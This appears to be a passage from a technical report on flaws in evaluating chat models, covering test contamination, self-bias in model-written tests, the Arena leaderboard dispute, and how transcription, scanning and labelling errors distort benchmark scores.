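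This is weak evidence about current generators, because Alpaca dates from 2023 and consists of single instructions for training a model. A tester today could ask for conversations in 68 languages. It is harder to ask for variety that nobody has thought of. One WildChat user, for example, switched from asking whether it is wrong to feel depressed to requesting code for a website.

Having many invented users doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. ImpactBench has thousands of scenarios, but a single model wrote every user's messages, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers too few populations, cultures and languages. AAVE speakers' lower success rates on τ-bench suggest that real users' backgrounds can affect results even when the task is the same.

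Generated conversations can include people whom public logs leave out or don't identify. Half of ImpactBench's simulated users are between 13 and 17, and researchers would struggle to publish thousands of real teenagers' conversations about self-harm or family conflict. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues don't claim that their results predict what happens to young people who use these models.

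## Contamination: when the model has already seen the test

A test can cover the right people and problems and still give too high a score if the model has already seen the test or similar data. Suppose a shop tests three models on the same 100 refund conversations. Model A's training data included them, which is text exposure. Model B was trained on 10,000 other chats from the same shop, which is same-source training. Model C has never seen the shop's data, but it wrote the test conversations, so it may benefit from generator self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test written by itself or a closely related model.

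These scores mislead in different ways. A may have memorised 100 answers and learned little else about refunds. B may be good at serving this shop's customers, which is all the shop needs to know, but its score would exaggerate how well it would do elsewhere. C may understand the customers easily because they write the way it does.

A test that has become too easy is a separate problem from contamination, and new conversations of the same difficulty can distinguish the two. A model that scores 99% because it is good at refunds will score about 99% on the new conversations, whereas a score that is inflated because the model has already seen the text should fall. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites such a comparison for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 13% for model families such as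 Mistral on an unpublished set built to match GSM8K. The check doesn't work for B or C unless the new conversations come from another shop or another writer.

### How public conversations reach training data

Developers train on chat logs because it improves their models. The Allen Institute for AI used 100,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-4's replies, to train its open model Tulu 3. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), leaving WildChat out lowered the AlpacaEval score of a small version of the model from 12.4 to 7.5.

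This makes the same log less useful as a test, because a replay of those conversations would give Tulu 3 prompts it had already been trained to answer. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't rule out the same problem in the models that Sheahan and Carroll tested on WildChat. Zhao and colleagues held back the conversations used for WildBench, so developers couldn't train on their text until the tasks became public. But developers could still train on the other million conversations.

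Tests can also end up inside logs, because people paste them into chatbots. The Tulu 3 team compared the user messages in public datasets with the prompts in common benchmarks:

| Dataset | Benchmark | Benchmark prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (GPT-4 part) | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 part) | JailbreakTrigger | 9.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Do-Anything-Now | 90.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | JailbreakTrigger | 75.0% |
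| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| Evol-CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |

Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger are safety tests whose prompts try to get a chatbot to break its rules. Zhao and colleagues found that WildChat users pasted in many such prompts from the internet, and Do-Anything-Now collects prompts of this kind, so the tests could overlap with WildChat even if nobody leaked them. Generated training data can overlap with tests too. The exercises in Evol-CodeAlpaca, written by a language model, matched most of the coding test HumanEval.

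The team removed the matching conversations, 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 part, before training. It left LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT out altogether.

Seeing a safety test in training doesn't necessarily raise a model's score on it. If GPT-4 complied with a harmful prompt, a model trained on that reply may comply too. Even with the matching prompts removed from the training data, Tulu 3's average safety score was slightly higher when it was trained without WildChat (95.2) than with it (93.1).

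### How developers find overlap, and what they miss

The Tulu 3 team counted a test prompt as matched if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt.

If each word counts as one token, the message "I bought a water bottle last week and I want to return it and get my money back on my card" has 21 tokens. A training prompt that repeats the first 12 words covers 57% of it, so the method flags the message. But if a training prompt repeats the whole message with "but" instead of the first "and", and "the money" instead of "my money", the longest shared sequence is seven words, so the method finds no overlap. A message shorter than eight tokens, such as "I want my money back", can never match on its own.

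Searching training data by meaning can catch reworded test prompts. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes checking for shared eight-token sequences, then searching for training text with a similar meaning. The Tulu 3 team also tried searching by meaning, but found it hard to tell a reworded test prompt from a merely similar one. This would be a serious problem for a shop, since thousands of customers ask for refunds in much the same words.

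Software bugs can also hide overlap. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a tool whose first version failed to remove SQuAD v2, a well-known reading test, because of an error in preparing the text.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tested detection methods by checking whether the items each method flagged had raised the model's score. They subtracted a model's score on the unflagged items from its score on the whole test. For example, if a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly but only 65% of the 800 unflagged ones, the estimated gain from contamination is five points. The flagged items might be easier, so this difference is only indirect evidence that contamination helped.

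Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, the team found that contamination checks missed many cases that mattered if they required matches longer than eight tokens or ignored text that appeared only a few times in the training data. The longest single match was usually a better guide than the total of all matches, because a question can share several stock phrases with unrelated documents. The team concluded that developers had often underestimated the effect of contamination when releasing models. The benchmarks were mostly exam questions and coding problems, so the size of the effect may differ for conversations.

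Overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data doesn't always mean the model was trained on the answers. CoQA and QuAC, both released in 2018, are dialogue sets in which one crowd worker asks another a series of questions about a passage. When OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data in 2020, it flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, as Al-Lawati and colleagues recount. QuAC was among them, but in the cases OpenAI inspected, the training data contained the Wikipedia passage without the workers' questions and answers. Training on the passage helps a model much less than training on the answers would. Both sets have now been online for eight years, answers included, so a high score from a current model is weak evidence of skill at conversation.

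### Training on Arena's conversations

A search for matching text can't detect same-source training, because the training and test prompts can all be different. The best-known evidence of its effects concerns the voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of votes involving its models. By their estimate, Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers could have trained on the data they received, but these figures don't show which of them did.

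To measure how much such training could help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. It compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena prompts in Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. As a check, it also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
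| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, a relative gain of 112%. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain was specific to Arena. But a multiple-choice exam can't show whether the model had improved at chat in general. The Arena data replaced a mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data, so the copies with more Arena data were probably also trained on more ordinary chat. Testing all three copies on prompts from another chat log would help separate the two explanations.

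Arena correctly replied that the experiment didn't measure performance on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard scores and Arena rankings, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data can inflate Arena-Hard scores, but weaker evidence that it can do the same on the public leaderboard.

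The two sides also disagreed about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on Arena before launching Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores is a selection problem rather than contamination, and Arena estimated that it adds about 11 rating points after 50 tests and that the effect shrinks as new votes arrive. But private tests also give a developer more conversations to train on. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to it.

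Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises to publish a list of retired models, and it marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, and Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests so they can improve their models. Since September 2025 it has also sold developers analyses based on its users' feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers can therefore still train on data from the same source as the test, and the arrangement is partly intended for that purpose.

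### Tests that models write for themselves

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts judged the translations. The scores ranked the models from 1 (best) to 3. Self-bias is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative figure means the model favours itself. If Claude ranks itself 1.2 on average and the others rank it 1.8, its self-bias is −0.6. The team then repeated the experiment with chat prompts.

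| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from Bemba to English | −0.591 | −0.202 | −0.617 |
| Chat prompts in Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |
| Chat prompts in Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Chat prompts in English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |

The three models write poorly in Bemba, a Zambian language, and in Aymara. In Bemba, each model used its own narrow set of patterns, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts in the two languages contained heavy repetition. A model translated its own repetitive text better than the other models did. In English, all three wrote more varied text with fewer distinctive patterns.

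Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean chat as near zero. This description fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about a fifth of a rank in all three languages. They mark none of the chat results as statistically significant, so it is unclear how much of this is chance.

These scores combine the advantages a model gets from writing a test and from judging it. For translations into English, replacing the judge with a separate program removed most of the average self-bias for Claude (from −0.550 to −0.093) but little of it for GPT-4.1 (from −0.294 to −0.239).

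A model can also gain from wrong answers it writes into a test. Suppose a model misreads a shop's rules while writing a test and records the wrong refund for Mei. When it takes the test, it will probably make the same mistake and get credit for it, while a model that reads the rules correctly will lose a point. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such errors were the largest source of self-bias when seven models wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding.

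Yuan and colleagues divide a model's score on a test by the average score of all seven models, which adjusts for the test's difficulty. They define self-bias as this relative score on the model's own test minus its relative score on a human-made test, so a positive figure means the model has an advantage on its own test. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test, where the average is 60%, has a relative score of 1.1. If it is exactly average on the human-made test, its self-bias is 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Wrong answers accounted for 67% and 80% of the effect, respectively, and the rest came from the choice of questions and the writing style.

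This largest source of bias should matter less in open-ended chats, which have no stored answers, but it could matter a great deal for refund tasks with one correct outcome. The human-made test is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Some models looked unusually weak on all the generated tests, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination that had inflated those models' scores on the human-made test.

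Evidence from tool-using agents is more reassuring on average. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models from many families explore live software tools, then turned the successful runs into tasks. They scored 24 models on 750 tasks, using a program instead of an LLM judge. Models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by their own family, and the median difference was −0.2.

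Individual models differed widely, however. The model glm-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, and gpt-5.4-mini had a gap of 28.2 points. Part of each gap could arise if a family happened to write easier tasks, which would help every model. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, the ranking hardly changed, but glm-5.1 fell from second place to third. Its overall score dropped by only 3.9 points because its family had written roughly 15% of the tasks. If that family had written the whole test, glm-5.1 might have scored more than 20 points higher.

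None of these studies measured whether an agent does better when the simulated user is a model from the same family. A tester could check this by pairing several agents with several simulated users from the same set of model families, then seeing whether each agent does unusually well with the user from its own family, after adjusting for how easy that user is for all the agents.

### Does renewing a test solve the problem?

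Generated conversations are easy to replace, so they may seem to escape contamination. Arena, then called LMArena, made a similar argument for its constantly changing human prompts, writing that "the models can't memorize a test." The same post praised pre-release data for helping models suit the preferences of Arena's users.

New conversations prevent text exposure if more than their wording is new. In τ-bench, the simulated Mei phrases her messages differently in each run, but the orders, the shop's policy and the correct figure of $41.64 stay the same. A model trained on the published task could reproduce the figure from its training data, however she asks for it.

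Replacing a test's questions with new ones helps less when the model has trained on data from the same source as the test. The Tulu 3 team had GPT-4o write about 30,000 instructions using 25 kinds of constraint from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When the team left out this and their other generated data, the model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. A new version of IFEval with the same 25 kinds of constraint would presumably give Tulu 3 much the same advantage, even if none of its sentences appeared in the training data.

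New items can also share patterns from the model that generated them. Xu and colleagues told the models to vary topic, length and style, but each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. The team didn't find this in English, but it compared only strings of characters. That measure would miss shared behaviour, such as never giving up, which simulated customers can show in English.

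Human prompts repeat too. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Training on one month's prompts therefore helps prepare a model for the next month's test. Old logs become less useful for this as users change. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

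Researchers could directly test whether replacing old test conversations with new ones from the same generator solves contamination. They could train a model on one batch of generated conversations, then test it on a new batch from the same generator and another from a different one. If its score rose much more on the batch from the same generator, replacement wouldn't be enough.

### Defences and their costs

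A shop can keep its test conversations private, but then outsiders can't check its results. To run the test, it must send the prompts to the servers of the model's developer, so it relies on the developer not to keep them for training.

Keeping test conversations private offers less protection against contamination when the developer is also the tester. OpenAI's replays used conversations from people who had allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, so some of the same conversations could have been in the new model's training data. Training on conversations from the same source doesn't harm a forecast about ChatGPT, because its future users come from that source too. But training on the replayed conversations themselves could make the new model look better or worse on those prompts than it will be on new ones.

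Using only conversations recorded after a model's training ended ensures that the model hasn't seen their text, apart from messages that people repeat. But the shop then needs a constant supply of new conversations, and its scores from different months aren't directly comparable. If an old model scored 60% on January's chats and a new one scores 65% on June's, June's chats may have been easier. If a program does the scoring, running the old model on June's chats as well would show whether they were. Human raters may also change their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines this using Arena votes on unchanged model versions.

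Developers can instead remove contaminated items from the test. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports results on only 804 of 1,000 prompts from the safety test BeaverTails because the other 196 overlapped with the training data. Removing items shrinks the test, may change its mix of prompts, and requires access to the training data.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing a test as the internal numbers a model computes when reading it, instead of as text. A model could answer from those numbers, but a developer would have no text to train on. The method depends on nobody being able to reconstruct the text, and on converting the numbers accurately for each new model. It suits fixed prompts better than simulated users, which have to write new messages during the test.

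Using several generators reduces self-bias. Yuan and colleagues combined tests from different models, had the models reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct mistakes, and gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined test. These steps raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833, but they require many more model runs and can't correct biases that all the generators share. For example, if every simulated customer is patient and has the order number ready, combining seven sets of them won't produce a customer who has lost the email and leaves after the first mistake.

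## Errors introduced by recording, transcription and digitisation

Recorded conversations don't have the biases that language models share as writers, but they can pick up errors before the tested model reads them. Chat logs are already text, whereas phone calls need transcribing by a typist or speech recogniser, and old paper transcripts need scanning. Each step can change what a person seems to have said, and the model's score then depends partly on how well it handles these errors.

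### From a phone call to a test item

Suppose a shop wants to turn a recorded call from Mei into a test for its new agent. The recording has already lost some of the sound, because a phone line that samples sound 8,000 times a second keeps only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. This removes much of the difference between "s" and "f".

Software then has to work out who spoke when, a step called speaker separation or diarisation. If it assigns Mei's "yes" to the agent, the transcript no longer shows that Mei, the customer, accepted the offer.

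Next, a person or a machine transcribes the recording, and many teams use both. For *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), software separated the speakers and transcribed 240 practice consultations by medical students, and the team measured the software's errors against manually corrected versions. Correcting a draft takes less work than typing from scratch, but a corrector can easily overlook a wrong word that makes sense in context.

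Some recognisers produce no punctuation, so another program has to add it, and its choices can change the meaning. "No refund, please" and "No. Refund, please" contain the same words. *Why Aren't We NER Yet?* (Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues, 2023), a study of programs that find names and dates in text, gives a longer example. "I am to see Dr Smith at 9 am on Monday, May 14th" can come out as "at nine I am on monday" followed by "may for teen". In one version, the name-finding program labelled the hesitation "uhm" as an organisation.

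Before sharing the transcript, the shop removes personal details. If it replaces every name with the same word, Mei and the sister she bought the chair for will look like the same person. If it deletes the order number, an agent that correctly asks for it will seem to have ignored something Mei already said. The shop can avoid both problems by using invented names and numbers consistently, as long as it makes the same changes in the test's order database.

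Finally, an annotator records what Mei wanted and what the right outcome would have been. An annotator who works from the transcript without listening to the call can copy earlier mistakes into the answer key.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the transcript replaces with others, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words spoken.

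If a customer says "I did not approve that" and the recogniser outputs "I did approve that", it has deleted one word out of five. The word error rate is 20%, and the meaning is reversed. If another customer says "Um, I did approve that" and the recogniser produces the same transcript, the rate is still 20%, but the missing word does not change the meaning.

The word error rate can also exceed 100%. If a recogniser transcribes "no" as "not at all", it replaces one word and adds two, which gives a rate of 300% with almost no change in meaning. Long turns count for more than short ones when testers pool all the words. If the recogniser omits one customer's single-word "no" and transcribes another's 99-word story perfectly, the pooled rate is 1%.

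In *WER is Unaware* (2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues tested how well word error rate reflects the clinical importance of transcription errors. Two clinicians compared 298 things patients had said with a speech recogniser's transcript of each, and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most wouldn't have. Word error rate correlated poorly with the clinicians' judgements, and so did measures designed to compare meaning.

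Measures tied to a particular task seem to work better than word error rate. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 32 hours of spoken instructions for computer-use agents and measured how much of the information needed for each task survived transcription. This predicted task completion better than word error rate did, with a correlation 0.246 higher.

The calculation also assumes that the human transcript is correct. Hume AI, a voice technology company, tested 11 open speech recognisers and found that several of the highest-scoring ones reproduced a benchmark's transcripts even when the audio contradicted them. This contamination makes those recognisers look more accurate than they would be on a shop's calls.

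### What transcripts leave out by convention

A transcript with no wrong words still omits most of how people spoke. For example, ordinary spelling doesn't show which word is stressed in "I did not approve that". Stress on "I" suggests that somebody else approved it, while stress on "that" suggests that the speaker approved something different.

Transcripts also place turns one after another, even when the speakers overlapped. Suppose an agent reads out a refund amount and then a restocking fee, and the customer says "yes" to the amount while the agent is still talking. If the transcriber puts the "yes" after the agent's full turn, the customer seems to accept the fee as well.

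Transcribers choose what to keep according to their purpose. For *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (2026), a linguist marked hesitations, short pauses, overlaps and intonation, but left out capitals and punctuation. The resulting transcripts preserve more of the conversation than ordinary text does, but look less like the text language models usually process.

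Transcription choices affect comparisons between recorded and generated conversations. Generated speakers rarely say "uh-huh", and Mayor and colleagues could measure this difference only because Switchboard's transcribers had written the "uh-huh"s down. If a company deletes hesitations and false starts from its call transcripts, the recorded conversations will look more like generated ones than they are.

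Even a perfect transcript of speech is an odd substitute for typed chat. Szymański and colleagues trained a name-finding program on a mixture of news, web text and conversations. Its F1 score was 0.83 on similar material, 0.51 on Switchboard calls and 0.37 on company earnings calls. Recognition errors can't explain any of this gap, because all three tests used correct transcripts, but differences in labelling may explain some of it. The program is also much weaker than a current language model.

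### Transcripts on paper

Older interviews and hearings may survive only as typed pages. Turning one into a test item requires scanning the pages and converting the images to text with character-recognition software. The software first has to work out the layout. If the speakers' names are in the left margin, it may read all the names and then all the speech, so that nobody can tell who said what. A page number can also end up in the middle of someone's answer.

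Optical character recognition (OCR) software may misread characters in scanned text. In *MultiOCR-QA* (2025), Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues studied scans of old newspapers, books and manuscripts. In the English scans, on average, about 10% of characters and about 26% of words were wrong. The word rate is higher because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. Old typefaces are especially easy to misread. For example, the long "s" in older German printing looks like an "f".

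The team had six language models answer questions using either the scanned text or a corrected version. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 included the right answer in 60.0% of its English responses with corrected text and 54.3% with scanned text. In French, its score fell from 57.6% to 46.1%. Its fall in German, from 16.4% to 6.5%, is poor evidence of the effect of scanning, because the "corrected" German text was itself full of errors and native speakers gave the German answer key 1.59 out of 5 for correctness.

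Automatic correction had mixed effects. On 513 English questions, the model Gemma 2 repaired the scanned text before answering. Exactly correct answers rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. With human corrections, the figures were 16.8% and 58.1%. The repairs may have replaced some unusual but correct words with more familiar ones.

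None of this material is conversational, so Piryani and colleagues had no reason to test whether speaker labels survive digitisation. A typed interview from 1975 would probably scan with fewer errors than a newspaper from 1850, but it could lose those labels.

### Which errors belong in the test

Whether an error belongs in a test depends on the system the shop plans to use. If its agent answers the phone through a speech recogniser, it will receive misheard order numbers every day, and a test with perfect transcripts would overstate its success. But if the agent answers typed chats, it will never receive misheard phrases such as "may for teen", and a low score caused by such errors would be misleading. It also won't encounter scanning errors or typing mistakes by transcribers, which exist only in the archive.

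A test of a voice agent should also include the kinds of transcription errors the agent will encounter in use. Old and new speech recognisers get different words wrong, so testers should keep the audio and transcribe it with the recogniser they intend to use. Some voice agents process sound directly, and testing those properly requires the audio.

Recognition errors often affect the words a voice agent most needs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports problems recognising names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses in telecom and retail conversations. Some callers gave their phone number in the format the system had requested, but the system still misrecognised it. It then repeated its question, and more callers ended up with a human agent.

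In a live call, the agent can notice a mistake and ask again. PolyAI's *Is word error rate just a vanity metric?* claims that task success on the company's own calls stayed almost flat as meaning-changing errors accumulated, because callers spent extra turns clarifying. PolyAI sells voice agents, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), however, agents repaired only 24% to 37% of the wrong entries they checked with the caller, even though the simulated caller spelled accurately and corrected mistakes. The two findings may be compatible, since an agent can often complete a general request after a misunderstanding but needs every character of an email address. A replay can't measure recovery because it ends with the agent's next reply.

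Transcription errors are only part of what makes voice difficult. *τ-Voice* (2026) reports success rates of 85% in text, 51% with clean speech and 38% in realistic audio. Of 48 failures on tasks that became too hard only in realistic audio, transcription caused 16 and faulty reasoning caused another 16. Adding misheard words to a text test would therefore reproduce only some of the problems.

The kind of background sound matters too. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed 38.7% of simulated calls with clean audio and 41.4% with street noise, but only 8.6% with a television on. Some agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken. Two of the setups ran without noise reduction, so a shop that uses it might get better results. Still, a tester who added only street noise would have missed the problem.

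### μ-Bench

*μ-Bench*, by Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues, describes a test of speech recognisers that Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, built from phone audio. The test contains 4,270 utterances from 250 calls in English, Spanish, Turkish, Vietnamese and Mandarin. Echavia and colleagues call these real customer-service conversations, but according to the dataset's documentation, the calls were scripted exchanges with an AI banking agent. Callers used their own phones, wherever they were, to dispute transactions or ask for higher credit limits.

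The audio is therefore more realistic than studio recordings, with background noise, interruptions and hesitation. But the calls are scripted, so researchers can't use them to learn what bank customers ask or how they explain it. Sierra also cut the calls into single utterances by the caller, and its licence permits their use only for testing transcription. A shop could use μ-Bench to choose a speech recogniser for its phone line, but would need other conversations to test the agent.

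Echavia and colleagues supplemented the word error rate with an "utterance error rate", which uses a language model to separate errors that change the meaning from superficial ones. Two recognisers that each make 20 errors in 400 words have the same word error rate of 5%, even if one drops only "uh" and the other gets card digits wrong. The team found that recognisers with similar word error rates could differ widely in utterance error rate. Mandarin transcription could also be five times less accurate than English, so an English test would not have been enough to choose a recogniser for all five languages.

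### How much errors lower scores

Wang, Su and Xiong (*When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, 2026) measured the effect of individual words. They made one small edit at a time to the correct transcripts of 210 spoken requests, such as changing "22" to "32" in a request to set the temperature. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then had to choose the action the speaker had wanted. The edits to each request were the same size and type, so the word error rate couldn't explain differences in their effects.

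| Part of the request that changed | Fall in correct actions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
| Number, date or identifier | 21.9 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Word showing what the speaker wants done | 12.4 |
| Other detail needed for the action | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other word | 1.4 |

Real speech recognisers also lowered the scores. On all 594 requests, the model chose correctly 82.3% of the time with perfect transcripts and 71.9% to 74.9% of the time with transcripts from three recognisers, whose word error rates were only 6.3% to 8.1%. The speech was synthetic, and each request needed at most one action. A larger model in a longer conversation might work out more of the misheard words from context.

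In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) turned longer transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases into synthetic speech, added echo and increasingly loud office sounds, and transcribed the audio with the speech recogniser Whisper. Four language models then summarised the conversations, answered questions about them and labelled the function of individual utterances.

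For each model and task, the team calculated a noise-toleration point, the lowest word error rate at which the score was significantly worse than with a perfect transcript. For summaries, it ranged from 7% to 30% across models. For question answering, it was 5% for Llama 3.1 and 34% for Mistral. Mistral did much worse than Llama 3.1 on perfect transcripts, so its score had less room to fall, and its higher toleration point doesn't make it the better choice. The toleration point also depends on the size of the test, since a small test can detect only large drops.

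Errors also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o mini wrote the preferred summaries when transcripts were fairly accurate, but the other three models overtook it as errors increased. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, so it could have favoured its own summaries. But Llama 3.1 also overtook GPT-4o mini in question answering, where the team compared answers with a stored text. A badly transcribed archive could therefore lead a shop to choose the wrong model for typed chat, even if every model is tested on transcripts with the same errors.

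Shapira and colleagues then used the correct transcripts to repair one type of word at a time. In question answering, repairing names improved all four models the most relative to the amount of text repaired. Repairing verbs generally helped much less. A team with limited time for corrections should probably start with names and, given the results of Wang and colleagues, numbers and negations.

### When errors don't lower the score

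In one medical test, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with automatic transcripts than with manual ones. For *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues*, Cuayáhuitl and Jang (2026) recorded medical students consulting volunteers who played patients. They gave language models part of a conversation and asked them to pick the doctor's actual next sentence from 20 options. Claude chose correctly 71.1% of the time with manual transcripts and 74.7% with automatic ones.

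This is weak evidence that transcription errors are harmless, let alone helpful. The two figures come from different sets of 1,062 and 1,104 questions, so the second set may have been easier. Even if every question were independent, a gap of 3.5 points would fall just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 mini's score hardly changed, from 49.2% to 50.5%, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 62.7% to 56.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

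The test was also easy. A machine transcribed only the patients' turns, so the doctors' turns contained no recognition errors. The 19 wrong options were random sentences from doctors across the whole dataset, which covers dementia, heart failure, shoulder pain and angina. If the doctor has just asked about a shoulder, a model can rule out questions about memory without understanding anything the patient said. Choosing the right option would depend more on the patient's words if the wrong options came from the same stage of similar consultations.

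Errors can leave a score unchanged for other reasons. Mei may give her order number twice, so losing it once does no harm. A recogniser may also drop hesitations and repeated words, which makes the text easier to read than a faithful manual transcript. This could have helped Claude, but Cuayáhuitl and Jang didn't test whether it did.

With some scoring methods, transcript errors can raise a model's score without improving its summaries. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, compared small models' summaries of French political debates with human summaries. After the team damaged the transcripts, a small Llama model's similarity score rose from 50.6 to 59.4. The team attributes the increase to the model repeating fragments of the debates.

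An unchanged average can also hide many changed answers. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, altering a negation turned 58 of the model's 210 answers from right to wrong, but accidentally turned four from wrong to right. If a recogniser's errors spoiled 50 answers and corrected another 50, the score would stay the same, although half the affected customers would be worse off. Testers can detect this by running the same items with both transcripts and counting the changes in each direction.

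### Adding errors on purpose

Real recordings with reliable transcripts are scarce, so researchers often damage clean text deliberately. The simplest method uses handwritten rules. Abrougui and colleagues removed speaker names, capitals and punctuation from the debates, replaced some words with similar-sounding ones or a marker for an unknown word, and inserted interjections. They also shuffled pieces of neighbouring text to imitate a fault in their company's system. Losing the formatting and speaker names harmed their two best models' performance more than the wrong words did. They had only five real debates for comparison, so it is hard to say how closely the rules matched the company's actual transcripts.

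Another method copies the mistakes of a particular speech recogniser. In *Are LLMs Robust for Spoken Dialogues?* (2024), Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues used a small version of Whisper to transcribe recordings of crowd workers reading customers' lines from MultiWOZ aloud, then counted its mistakes for each word. Whisper transcribed "book" correctly 94.6% of the time, for example, and as "look" 2.2% of the time. A program then made the same substitutions at the same rates in the written dialogues.

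| Same dialogues | Word error rate | Sentences with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Read aloud and transcribed | 12.3% | 54.9% |
| Written, with artificial errors | 16.4% | 90.3% |

The artificial errors affected far more sentences. Mousavi and colleagues attribute the higher error rate mainly to punctuation, which their program removed and counted as missing words. Real errors probably also cluster more, because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects several words in a row. If each word independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of ten-word sentences will contain an error. If the same number of errors is concentrated in the worst recordings, making every word there wrong, only 10% of sentences will. An agent that can ask a caller to repeat an unintelligible sentence may do well when errors are concentrated and badly when they are spread out.

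Shapira and colleagues added noise to audio and then transcribed it, which is more realistic because the errors come from an actual speech recogniser. But they started with synthetic speech, which lacks the overlapping speakers and varied voices heard on a shop's phone line.

A spoken test can also differ from a written one in ways unrelated to speech. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, a small model tracked customers' requests correctly in 53.6% of written turns but only 21.2% of spoken ones. They attribute the drop to new hotel names, restaurant names and times, which the creators of the spoken version had added so that models couldn't rely on names from training. Attributing the whole drop to speech recognition would greatly overestimate how much recognition errors hurt performance.

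### Wrong labels

A benchmark's labels can be wrong even when every word of the conversation is right, and *MultiWOZ* (2018) is the best-known case. Crowd workers typed its conversations, so no speech recogniser was involved, but the labels recording what each customer wanted contained errors and inconsistencies. Mousavi and colleagues list four later versions, 2.1 to 2.4, in which other researchers tried to improve the labels.

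A single labelling error can greatly distort scores because of how researchers usually score this task. After each customer message, the model must list everything the customer has asked for so far, and the whole list must match the label. Suppose a customer sends seven messages and asks for a cheap hotel in the third. If the annotator misses "cheap" and never adds it, the last five labels are wrong. A perfect model would match only two of the seven labels and score 29%, while a model that missed the same word could score 100%.

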